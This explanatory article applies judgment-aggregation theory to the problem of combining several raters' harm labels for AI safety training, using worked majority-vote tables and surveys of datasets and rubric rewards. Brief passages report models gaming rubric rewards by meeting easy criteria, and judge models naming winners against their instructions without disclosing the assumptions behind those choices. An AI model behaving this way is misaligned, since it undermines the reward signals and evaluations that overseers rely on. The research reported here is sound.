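# Combining several raters' harm judgments into one AI training label: judgment aggregation and its paradoxes

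## How consistent raters can produce a contradictory majority

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine several people's answers to connected questions into one set of answers for the group. It is part of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and it grew out of the finding that a majority's answers can contradict one another even when each member's answers are consistent. Legal scholars worked this out for courts with several judges. The same contradiction can arise when developers combine raters' harm labels by majority vote to train an AI system.

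### How a harm label is made

A harm dataset is a collection of items, typically short texts such as a social media comment or a chatbot's reply. Several raters, also called annotators or crowdworkers, judge each item. Some are experts, and others are laypeople who work through an online platform.

A rater often answers more than one yes-or-no question about an item, such as whether it contains hate speech and whether it gives dangerous instructions. Each question is a criterion. The rater's judgment of the whole item as "unsafe" or "safe" is the overall verdict. A linking rule determines the overall verdict from the criteria, for instance "unsafe if at least one criterion is met". One rater's answers on all the criteria and overall verdict form a judgment set. Theorists call the criteria premises, the overall verdict the conclusion, and the full list of propositions up for judgment, each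 with its negation, the agenda. If the criteria are "hateful" and "dangerous", the agenda has six members: hateful, dangerous, unsafe, and the negation of each.

The developers then need something to train on, whether they are building a classifier, which sorts new items into safe and unsafe, or a reward model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward model as the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first judge a language model's outputs against criteria such as "helpful" or "unbiased". Developers then fit the reward model, usually a neural network, so that its scores match those judgments, and finally train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

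When raters disagree about an item, its training target is usually a hard label, a single value such as "unsafe". According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), the standard way to choose that value is a majority or plurality vote, sometimes with extra weight for raters who seem more reliable. The alternative is a soft label, or distributional target, which records the share of raters who gave each answer.

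Researchers often take majority votes on several questions about the same item. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people answered several questions about each of 100 moral dilemmas, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.92 on what would benefit the person in the dilemma but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which decision was right. In *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of how language models convey political information, the raters were three smaller models that answered yes or no to every question about each output. The researchers took a majority vote on each question, then combined the results into a score.

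Column-by-column voting can produce a contradiction only when a rule links the columns. Leaving out the rule doesn't solve the problem, because the criteria alone may not determine a result. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example with two pass-or-fail criteria for travel plans. Different weightings of the criteria favor different plans, and the written rubric permits all of those weightings.

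### Three judges and three raters

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) introduces the field with a version of the textbook case, a breach-of-contract lawsuit. Three judges must decide whether the contract prohibited the defendant from doing a certain thing, and whether the defendant did it. The defendant is legally liable if and only if both answers are yes.

| | Contract forbade the act | Defendant did the act | Defendant liable |
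|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (upholds the claim) | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 (thinks the defendant didn't do it) | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 (thinks the contract allowed it) | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly. If the court votes on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If it votes on the two issues and then applies the law to the results, the defendant loses, because a two-to-one majority finds against the defendant on each issue. The first procedure is called conclusion-based aggregation. Each member applies the linking rule privately, and the group votes on the overall verdicts. In the second, premise-based aggregation, the group votes on each criterion and applies the linking rule to the results.

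Suppose three raters judge a chatbot's reply under the rule "unsafe if hateful or dangerous". Rater A finds it hateful but not dangerous. Rater B finds it not hateful but dangerous, because the advice could get someone hurt. Rater C finds it neither hateful nor dangerous.

| | Hateful | Dangerous | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | no | yes |
| Rater B | no | yes | yes |
| Rater C | no | no | no |
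| Majority | no | no | yes |

Two of three raters call the reply unsafe, yet each possible ground for calling it unsafe is voted down two to one. A developer who counts overall verdicts will train the model to treat the reply as harmful, while one who first settles each criterion by majority will use the same raters' judgments to train it to treat the reply as fine.

The contradiction is starker if we add a third criterion, "false", and replace Rater C with a rater who flags only that. All three raters then say "unsafe", but each criterion is still voted down two to one, so a vote on the criteria gives "safe" despite the raters' unanimous verdict.

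The contract case needs both conditions and the harm case needs only one, but they have the same structure with yes and no exchanged. If an item is unsafe when it is hateful or dangerous, then it is safe only when it is neither. In symbols, with *h* for hateful, *d* for dangerous and *u* for unsafe, the rule *u* ↔ (*h* ∨ *d*) is equivalent to ¬*u* ↔ (¬*h* ∧ ¬*d*). If we relabel the columns "free of hate", "free of danger" and "safe", Rater C, who flagged nothing, answers yes three times, like Judge 1. Rater A's answers match Judge 3's, and Rater B's match Judge 2's. An odd number of raters cannot tie, so a majority against a proposition is a majority for its negation, and the majority answers in the bottom row are reversed too.

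The linking rule determines the direction in which the two procedures can disagree. Under "any criterion suffices", everyone who flags hate also says "unsafe", so "unsafe" gets at least as many votes as any one criterion. Voting on the criteria can therefore turn an unsafe verdict into a safe one, but never the reverse. Now suppose a dataset counts a threat as unsafe only if it is both credible and aimed at a real person. When all criteria must hold, as they must here, voting on them can only err the other way, yielding "unsafe" where most raters said "safe". An auditor who knows the linking rule therefore knows which way the labels will lean if the developer voted on the criteria.

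Both patterns can also occur with more than three raters. In List's parallel example of a government, each of the three rows stands for a third of the members. Each row in the table above could likewise stand for 100 of 300 raters.

### From the courtroom to a general theory

The harm table is nearly the same as the example that began the modern literature. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager imagine a criminal appeal on two grounds, either of which would be enough to reverse the conviction: that the confession was coerced, and that the jury was improperly selected. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third rejects both. An issue-by-issue vote affirms the conviction, although two of the three judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager found this unfair, since the defendant would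 stay in prison merely because those two judges disagree about the reason. But they also saw an advantage in voting this way, because a court that must agree on its reasons is more likely to treat similar cases alike.

The contract case, now much better known, seems to have come later. List credits it to the 1986 article, but Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, dates it to 1993 and calls the 1986 attribution a common mistake. Kornhauser had introduced the name "doctrinal paradox" in 1992. The 1993 article, Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many*, built a theory of courts around the paradox and concluded that neither way of voting is always better. In *The Many as One* (2004), they drew the contract table again and entered both answers, "Y / N", for the court's collective view of liability.

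In 2001, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem could arise in any group that has to take a position on several connected matters, such as a review panel, regulatory authority or club, and that it had little to do with law. He called this wider problem the "discursive dilemma". *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001; in print 2002) then stated the problem in formal logic and proved that it is not limited to simple majority voting.

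Others had seen parts of this long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* cites structurally similar observations by the mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. List describes Vacca's example as much like the contract case. In 1952 the French mathematician Guilbaud, who had recently read Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, tried to extend it from preferences to opinions of all kinds. Mongin reports that List and Pettit did not know of this work. Guilbaud avoided general proofs, so it is hard to judge how much he anticipated.

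### Two problems that usually travel together

Mongin insists that the "doctrinal paradox" and the "discursive dilemma" are different, though many writers treat them as the same. The difference is useful to anyone writing labelling instructions.

The doctrinal paradox occurs when voting on the criteria and voting on the overall verdict give opposite results, so it presupposes that someone has already sorted the questions into criteria and verdict. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within a single set of majority judgments and doesn't require that sorting. In List's example, the members of a government vote on three propositions: the country can afford a budget deficit, if it can afford one then it should spend more on health care, and it should spend more on health care. One third of the members accept all three, one third accept only the first, and one third accept only the second.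 Majorities therefore accept the first two propositions but reject the third, which follows from them.

With a fixed linking rule and an odd number of raters, the two problems occur on exactly the same items. Voting on the criteria gives the verdict that the rule derives from the criterion majorities. The bottom row of the table breaks the rule, and the two procedures disagree, exactly when the majority verdict differs from this derived verdict. An auditor can therefore find both problems by searching a dataset for either one.

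List and Pettit treat the legal doctrine, the rule that links the questions, as one more proposition, which every judge accepts and the court votes on along with everything else. Mongin objects that a doctrine may be more like a command than a proposition, and that courts do not normally vote on it alongside the facts of the case. Mongin's view fits a labelling project whose instructions spell out the linking rule, because the designers set the rule and the raters apply it. But if the instructions ask only for an overall impression of harm, each rater may be using a private rule, so a rater who flags hate and still answers "safe" has not necessarily made a mistake. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows how to represent this situation by adding the connection between the questions to the things on which people may disagree.

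The problem remains when raters give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total equals the product of their other two estimates. The median estimates are 106 thousand euros per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to 2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is 2,900 billion. Averaging also fails, since the average estimates multiply to 3,090 billion while the average estimate of the total is about 3,016 billion. A harm score that multiplies how likely an injury is by how bad it would be can fail in the same way. Adding the criterion scores is safer, because the average of the raters' sums always equals the sum of their average scores. With medians, the two can differ even for sums.

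### How this differs from a voting cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet described a well-known voting paradox in 1785. Suppose three raters rank three chatbot replies from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no reply beats both of the others.

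The ranking example has the same formal structure as the contract example. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, turns each ranking into yes-or-no answers. Here the questions are whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether A is better than C. The first rater answers yes to all three, the second says yes only to the middle question, and the third says yes only to the first. The majority answers are therefore yes, yes, no, as they were for the contract. Transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, plays the role that the law played in the contract example.

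The two situations still call for different precautions. A cycle can only arise when people compare at least three alternatives. The contradiction over harm can arise with a single item and no comparison, so a developer who asks raters to judge each reply separately instead of ranking replies eliminates cycles but remains exposed to the contradiction. Kornhauser and Sager make both points in their 1986 article. They reject the argument that cycles must make a court's decisions inconsistent, because judges only have to pick the outcome they think correct and need not rank all the possible ones. A few pages later, they discuss the criminal appeal, in which the panel runs into difficulty even though no judge ranks anything.

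They also hold that one kind of vote expresses a preference and the other a judgment. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is mistaken. But if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one of them is wrong, and each has some reason to reconsider. Harm labels don't all fit neatly into either category. "This recipe would produce a toxic gas" is plainly a judgment, but whether a joke is hateful may depend on who is reading it. Bachmann and colleagues allow that disagreement over such subjective labels can be legitimate rather than a sign of error. The contradictions in the tables can appear with either preferences or judgments, but the distinction matters a good deal to whether one should ask which procedure is more accurate.

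### What alignment research has made of it

Anyone who builds or audits a harm label has to decide what a model should learn from when the raters' judgment sets differ. They also need to know how often the label depends on whether the vote comes before or after the linking rule is applied. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and values, has come close to addressing these questions in several ways.

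Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should use social choice theory when the people who give feedback disagree. They warn in their introduction that naïve aggregation can lead to cyclical preferences or to "logically inconsistent conclusions", and cite List and Pettit for the second danger. Their detailed proposals are mostly about rankings and ratings, such as having a jury rank several replies and merging the rankings before they reach any reward model.

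Conitzer and colleagues come close to linked criteria when they suggest that respondents justify their rankings by saying how well each reply satisfies several principles from a fixed menu. The system would learn to rate replies on each principle separately and to combine those ratings into an overall one. The learned combination is in effect a linking rule. Suppose a developer built a yes-or-no version of this scheme and reduced every column to its majority answer before training. The three-rater table would then supply an example of a reply that violates neither principle but is unsafe, and the system would have to fit a combination rule to data that no sensible rule can explain. How much such examples would damage a trained model is an empirical question.

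Later work treats labelling itself as a collective decision. In May 2026, Bachmann and colleagues described annotators as voters who report the label they think fits best, and developers, who now use plurality by default, as free to choose among the many voting rules of social choice theory. In October 2026, Dietrich and List named combining several AI agents' inputs as another application of judgment aggregation, which would cover panels of judge models. Bachmann and colleagues, however, consider only the problem of choosing one label from a fixed set for each item. With two labels and an odd number of raters, majority voting on that single question cannot contradict itself. Contradictions become possible when there is a second criterion and a rule that connects it to the verdict.

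## Writing down the criteria and the rule that links them

To look for contradictions in a set of harm labels, an auditor needs a written record of the questions the raters answered and the rule that turns their answers into a verdict. Theorists often take the rule as given. In *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010), for instance, committee members judge a network protocol's security and scalability before deciding whether to deploy it, and they all accept how the decision depends on those two judgments. Labelling projects can't assume an agreed rule. Some publish one, but others leave it to a scoring formula or to each rater.

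### One flagged category is enough

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of questions and chatbot answers that crowdworkers checked for 14 kinds of harm, from hate speech and privacy violation to animal abuse. A question and its answer count as safe only if the rater finds the pair "risk-neutral" in all 14 categories, meaning that it neither causes nor promotes any of those harms. This is the "any criterion suffices" rule from the three-rater table, with 14 criteria instead of two. Because raters judge the question and answer together, a good answer to a vicious question can count as safe.

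The smaller release has 30,207 pairs with one crowdworker each, so there is nothing to aggregate. The larger one has 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct pairs, or 3.34 per pair on average. Its crowdworkers agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" 81.68% of the time. Ji and colleagues don't report agreement for the separate categories, so we can't tell how often raters who agreed that a pair was unsafe also agreed on the reason.

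The researchers added the 14 categories after their first method failed. For the first two weeks, crowdworkers judged in one step whether a pair was harmful and ranked the answers. They disagreed so much that a large share of the rankings was useless, and the researchers rejected every batch. The crowdworkers disagreed mostly about how far a wrong answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control or marijuana legalization. The team then replaced the single judgment with 14 yes-or-no questions and moved the ranking to a separate stage. Agreement in quality-control tests rose by about 15%. Over two months, it went from 60–70% to 88–92%.

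With the split, a false statement counts as harmful under the published instructions only if it bears on safety, law or morality. A garbled account of the events of January 6 is therefore safe, but assuring someone that 4,000 mg of salt is fine to eat is unsafe. A strongly one-sided opinion on a political subject is also unsafe. The designers answered the two disputed questions themselves instead of leaving them to the crowdworkers.

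The split may not deserve all the credit, since the researchers were also answering crowdworkers' questions almost daily. The quality-control tests also compared crowdworkers with the research team, so the rise shows that they learned the team's standard, which is different from agreeing among themselves. (Splitting a category can also change the result of a vote when no rater has changed their mind.)

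Ji and colleagues also compared ways of using the categories in training. They trained a language model with a penalty computed from 14 classifiers, one per category. When the penalty was the highest of the 14 probabilities, which is close to "any criterion suffices", GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers more harmless than the original model's in 64.5% of comparisons. With the average, the figure was 59.1%. They argue that the average did worse because the number of flagged categories is a poor guide to how bad an answer is, since one serious violation can be worse than several slight ones. But a penalty learned mainly from the raters' direct rankings of harmlessness beat both, at 82.6%, so the raters evidently saw something the categories didn't capture.

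### Thresholds, points and vetoes

Moderation services often apply the same rule to a classifier's scores. OpenAI's reference page, *Moderations*, lists 13 categories and an overall flag, which is on if the classifier flags any of them. According to Ji and colleagues, the service flags a category once its score passes a preset threshold. In an example from OpenAI's guide, *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. The guide doesn't give the thresholds. Developers can add their own, as in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, where sample code separately checks for violence scores above 0.5. The thresholds are part of the linking rule, and an auditor can't reproduce the verdicts without them.

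A service of this kind decides each category separately, then derives the flag from those decisions. A developer who trains such a classifier on the majority label for each category has in effect chosen premise-based aggregation, so a reply that raters flag for different reasons may end up labeled safe in the training data.

Rubrics used as rewards work differently. A judge, usually a language model, checks a response against a list of criteria, and a formula turns the results into a number that training tries to increase. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. Let *sᵢ* be 1 if the response meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *wᵢ* be the criterion's weight, which is negative for behavior to avoid. The reward is

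*R* = (sum of all *wᵢsᵢ*) / (sum of the positive *wᵢ*),

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, scores answers this way with weights between −10 and +10, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains.

Under such a formula, points for meeting some criteria can offset penalties for serious failures. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for explaining why, and takes away 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that does all three gets (10 + 5 − 8)/15, or 0.47. A response that gives only the explanation gets 5/15, or 0.33, although it doesn't recommend the dangerous dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that a model in training can learn to make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if the response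 meets all of them.

Other schemes add a veto or a minimum. In *RUBAS* (2026), a reward scheme for the safety of AI agents, breaking a "non-negotiable" criterion sets a whole dimension of the score to a penalty value. The scheme then averages the dimensions, so good results on the others can offset part of the penalty. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than a set number of its 30 criteria.

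*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) labels a response by adding two scores. A judge model rates the response from 1 to 3 for breach of policy and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 3 or less is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or more is unsafe. A 3 on one score and a 1 on the other total 4, so neither score alone can make a response unsafe, whereas a single category can in BeaverTails.

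CourtGuard has only one judge. With three, its rule would have the usual problem that the label can depend on whether we combine the judges' verdicts or their scores on each question. Suppose the judges scored a response 3 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 1 on the two questions. Two of the three totals are 5, so most of the judges find the response unsafe. But the median score on each question is 2, and a total of 4 makes the response borderline.

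A written rule should also cover links among the criteria. OpenAI's category "hate/threatening" is for hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the targeted group, so anyone who flags it should also flag "hate". *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes reward formulas that treat a rubric as an unordered checklist and ignore such dependencies. An auditor needs these dependencies to know which combinations of answers are consistent.

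### How projects combine their raters

With several raters, someone must also decide whether to combine their answers before or after applying the linking rule. Two well-known descriptions leave out this decision.

Ji and colleagues don't explain how several annotations of a pair become one safety label. Their total of 333,963 counts every annotation, which suggests that the release keeps them separate. But the raters who ranked answers in the second stage saw each answer already marked safe or unsafe, so the team must have had some way of choosing a single label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites BeaverTails as an example of majority voting, but Ji and colleagues don't describe a vote.

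Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of OpenAI's moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They found that imprecise instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgment and that subcategories greatly reduce disagreement. To measure label quality, they treated in-house auditors' answers as the truth. Their section on labelling gives no rule for handling disagreement between annotators. A later document, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), mentions "expert annotation" and refers readers to the 2022 paper for details.

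*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) is more explicit about how disagreements were settled. Two annotators labelled every post in its dataset from the social network Bluesky. In a random sample, they disagreed on 31 posts, settled 21 by discussion and left 10 to a third annotator, who also decided all 283 disagreements in the remaining subsets. If a label has only two values, the third annotator's decision amounts to a majority vote of three. The annotators also used their discussions to refine the guidelines.

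A dataset can also leave out the overall verdict. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rates chatbots' conversations with simulated teenagers as pass, partial or fail on each of 22 criteria, and deliberately gives the conversation no single pass-or-fail label. The criteria therefore can't contradict a verdict, but anyone who wants to train a safe-or-unsafe classifier on such data will have to supply a rule for turning the ratings into one label.

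### When the rubric leaves the verdict open

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, the November 2026 study with the travel-plan example, tested how language models judge answers when the criteria conflict. Its benchmark, TradeoffBench, has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the two answers are equal on every criterion. In the other 1,345, each answer is better than the other on at least one criterion.

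In the main test, the researchers gave the judges the exact result on every criterion, so the judges didn't have to read the answers. The judges were told to name a winner only if it was no worse on any criterion, and to report the result as undetermined if the criteria favored different answers. The instructions explicitly ruled out weighting the criteria, ranking them by priority, or counting which answer won on more of them.

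Six open-weight models, with extended reasoning switched off where they had it, correctly handled every pair without a conflict. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner anyway at rates from 8.85% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81.12% for GLM-4-9B. Many of these choices depended on which answer came first. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer in both orders, and it was always the answer that won on more criteria, so the models were following the majority rule that the instructions prohibited.

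Reasoning nearly eliminated these violations. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning didn't make up for a missing rule. When GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves and had the rule, it never named a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it didn't disclose the assumption that determined its choice. The response format also changed, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

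The same study shows how often people's judgments leave such a gap. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare chatbots on four criteria and also pick an overall winner, the cautious rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then allowed each criterion between 20% and 40% of the weight and named a winner wherever all such weightings agreed, which decided another 2.5% of the comparisons. Where the person had picked an overall winner, the rule contradicted that choice in 3.9% of the newly decided cases, compared with 0.9% of the earlier ones. Writing down a trade-off therefore decides more cases, but the raters might have decided some of them differently. A veto, such as "any credible threat makes a reply unsafe", needs a separate rule because weights can't express it.

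These experiments are about choosing between two answers, but harm instructions can have the same gap. If they list hatred, danger and falsehood without specifying which of these is enough for a "harmful" label, whoever gives the overall verdict has to decide that themselves.

### Raters with rules of their own

Oesterling and colleagues point out that many safety datasets give only one safe-or-unsafe label for each pair of user message and chatbot reply. They try to reconstruct each rater's private rule from such labels alone. Software first marks which concepts occur in a text, using a list of 483 for BeaverTails. They then fit a simple model to find combinations of concepts that predict when the rater will answer "unsafe". In one version, the rule has the form "unsafe if (*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*)", and a text that fits none of the combinations counts as safe.

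As a check, they instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as harmless in one run and drugs as harmless in another, and the method recovered the difference from the labels. For five language models acting as raters, the inferred rules of this form predicted 71% to 83% of the labels that were not used to infer them, so the rules are approximations that leave a fair number of each rater's decisions unexplained.

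The researchers then studied human raters using DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and still others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. In the examples given, safety experts had labelled all these replies safe.

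The only mistake Oesterling and colleagues see is the confusion about whose words to judge. The instructions had left unclear whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a harmful message. The researchers also find differences between demographic groups that may reflect different values. A majority vote on the label treats these three sources of disagreement alike, although misunderstandings require better rater training, unclear wording requires revision, and a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count.

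The method uses one list of detected concepts for all raters, so it attributes every difference between them to their rules. Suppose one rater sees no hatred in a joke, while another sees it but thinks that hateful jokes do no harm. Both answer "safe", so their labels for that joke can't show whether they disagree about the criterion or the rule. Asking them separately whether the joke is hateful would show which it is.

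### Putting the rule to a vote

If raters disagree about the rule, they could vote on it like any other question. Suppose three raters judge a sarcastic post and the general claim that anything hateful is unsafe. Rater B thinks the post is hateful but that this kind of sarcasm does no harm.

| | The post is hateful | Anything hateful is unsafe | The post is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | yes | yes |
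| Rater B | yes | no | no |
| Rater C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three raters are consistent, yet the majority accepts that the post is hateful and that hateful posts are unsafe, and denies that the post is unsafe. This contradiction can arise with only one criterion because the raters disagree about the rule, which acts as a second criterion. Had everyone accepted the rule "unsafe if and only if hateful", each rater's verdict would have matched their answer about hatred, and no contradiction could have occurred.

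The example also shows that an auditor who knows only the official rule can't predict which way the labels lean if some raters were privately using a different one. The majority's rule and the majority's answer about hatred together yield "unsafe", but two of the three raters said "safe". This reversal cannot happen when everyone applies "any criterion suffices".

Voting on each ground separately can also produce a rule that no rater holds. Suppose one rater thinks only hatred makes a reply unsafe, another only danger, and another only falsehood. Each ground loses two to one, so under the group's rule nothing is unsafe. If each rater instead accepts a different two of the three grounds, every ground wins two to one, and the group's rule is stricter than any rater's own.

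Something close to this vote already happens in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models each draft a checklist for the same question, and a model then merges the drafts, with instructions to keep only the items that most drafts support. If three drafts each warn of a different hazard, following that instruction strictly would delete all three warnings.

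It is safer to settle the rule once and review it as a whole before anyone rates an item. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summarizing clinical evidence, plans a similar process for its criteria. Physicians independently mark each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure", and the project settles their differences in writing before it freezes the rubric. That review was still under way in November 2026, so there are no results yet. Raters can still disagree about the criteria once the rule is frozen, but they will all be applying the same rule.

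### What to record

The most important record is each rater's answer to every criterion, with an anonymous identifier linking that rater's answers. The share of raters who flagged each criterion is not enough. In the three-rater harm table, one rater flagged hatred, another flagged danger, and both said "unsafe". If one rater had flagged both criteria and the others neither, the shares would be the same, but only that rater would have said "unsafe". A project that gives different criteria to different raters has the same problem, because it never obtains a complete judgment set from any of them.

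*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* shows why it matters to keep each rater's answers together. In MultiPref, four people compare the same two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gives an overall preference. The researchers took 2,707 comparisons and predicted a rater's overall preference from that rater's own criterion answers, using the rule that the preferred response must not be worse on any criterion. The prediction was wrong 16 times. When they used the average answers of the other three people instead, it was wrong 780 times. Using just one other person's answers did about as badly, so the errors came from combining one person's overall preference with someone else's criterion answers rather than from averaging.

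*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, which was possible because HealthBench's data include each physician's grade on each criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, even though they were judging only whether a response met one criterion. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, so a project should also store exactly what its raters saw. The typical case had only two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

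Raters should also give an overall verdict as a separate answer. If software derives the verdict from their answers on the criteria, every judgment set will automatically follow the official rule, and the data won't show when a rater would have called a reply safe that the rule flags. When a rater's verdict breaks the rule, a follow-up question can establish whether the rater made a mistake or was using a rule of their own.

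"Unsure" and "does not apply" need their own values. Under "any criterion suffices", a rater who is certain that a reply is hateful but unsure whether it is dangerous still has a definite verdict. If the rater is certain that the reply isn't hateful but unsure whether it is dangerous, there is no definite verdict, and storing "unsure" as "no" would count it as a vote for "safe". Ji and colleagues asked crowdworkers how confident they were in each annotation, which preserves some of this information. In SAFE-Teen, three clinicians reviewed each of 30 conversations and could answer that a criterion didn't apply. They gave three different answers on 46 of 658 conversation-criterion pairs, so a majority vote would have produced no label for those pairs.

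The record should include the rule, with its weights, thresholds, vetoes and links between criteria, and the date of every change. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* recommends logging any assumption added to reach a decision and then recomputing the results. The record should also give the version of any classifier whose scores the rule uses, because a threshold of 0.5 may not separate the same texts after an upgrade. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading its moderation model and that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration.

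## Testing whether the criteria can produce a contradiction

Once the criteria and the linking rule are written down, an auditor can work out, before anyone has rated an item, whether majority voting could produce a contradiction. For most labelling rules, the check takes a few minutes with pencil and paper. A developer can use theorems from the same family to find out whether counting the votes differently would help.

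### Four demands that cannot all hold

The theorems share a formal model, which Endriss (2016) sets out in *Judgment Aggregation* for an odd number *n* of raters. A judgment set is complete if it contains an answer to every question on the agenda, and consistent if all its answers could be true together under the linking rule. A profile is a list of judgment sets, one per rater. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a profile into one collective judgment set. Majority voting and "copy Rater A" are both aggregation rules.

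List and Pettit asked whether any aggregation rule could meet four conditions at once. Universal domain requires the rule to handle every possible combination of complete and consistent judgment sets from the raters. Collective rationality requires the result to be complete and consistent as well. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if two raters swap their judgment sets, so no rater's vote counts for more than another's. Systematicity requires the group's answer on a proposition to depend only on which raters accept it, and the same supporters to have the same effect whichever proposition they support.

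Majority voting meets all of these except the consistency part of collective rationality. List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule meets all four if the agenda contains two unconnected propositions *p* and *q* together with "*p* and *q*". List notes that the result also holds if the third proposition is "*p* or *q*" or "if *p* then *q*".

The three raters who judged the chatbot's reply are enough for a proof. Let *p* be "not hateful" and *q* be "not dangerous". Under the rule "unsafe if hateful or dangerous", a reply is safe when *p* and *q* both hold, so "unsafe" means "not both". Rater A flagged only hate, so A accepts *q* and "not both". Rater B flagged only danger, so B accepts *p* and "not both". Rater C flagged nothing, so C accepts *p* and *q*. Each of the three propositions therefore has exactly two supporters.

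Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which two raters support a proposition, and systematicity means that it doesn't matter which proposition they support. The aggregation rule must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three, and either result breaks the linking rule. If it accepts them, the reply is unsafe but neither hateful nor dangerous. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, so the reply is hateful, dangerous and safe.

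This argument doesn't depend on how many votes a proposition needs, so changing the threshold for all propositions alike doesn't avoid the problem. The argument also works for larger panels. Suppose that, of five raters, two flag nothing, one flags only hate, one flags only danger and one flags both. Then "not hateful", "not dangerous" and "unsafe" each have three supporters. Endriss gives a profile of this kind for every odd number of raters from three up.

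An even number of raters is worse because votes can tie. If two of four raters find a reply hateful and two don't, a method that treats all raters and all propositions equally must accept both "hateful" and "not hateful" or neither. This happens even when no rule links the questions. A project with two raters per item, as in much of the HealthBench data, therefore needs a tie-breaking rule before it considers contradictions between criteria.

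### Counting the members of a contradiction

The theorem rules out a perfect aggregation rule for certain agendas. An auditor usually wants to know only whether majority voting is safe for the questions in a particular project. A minimal inconsistent set is a contradictory set of propositions that becomes consistent when any one member is removed. Majority voting is safe exactly when no such set among the project's propositions has more than two members. Endriss credits this test to the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe.

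One half of the proof relies on any two majorities sharing at least one rater. If one majority accepts "hateful" and another accepts "safe", a rater who belongs to both has contradicted the linking rule, which can't happen because we assume that every rater is consistent. Majority voting therefore can't produce a contradiction between only two judgments.

The other half of the proof uses the fact that three majorities need not have a rater in common. Suppose three raters judge a minimal inconsistent set with three or more members. Rater A accepts every member except one, Rater B every member except a second, and Rater C every member except a third. Each rater is consistent, because removing any member from the set makes it consistent. Yet every member gets at least two of the three votes, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set.

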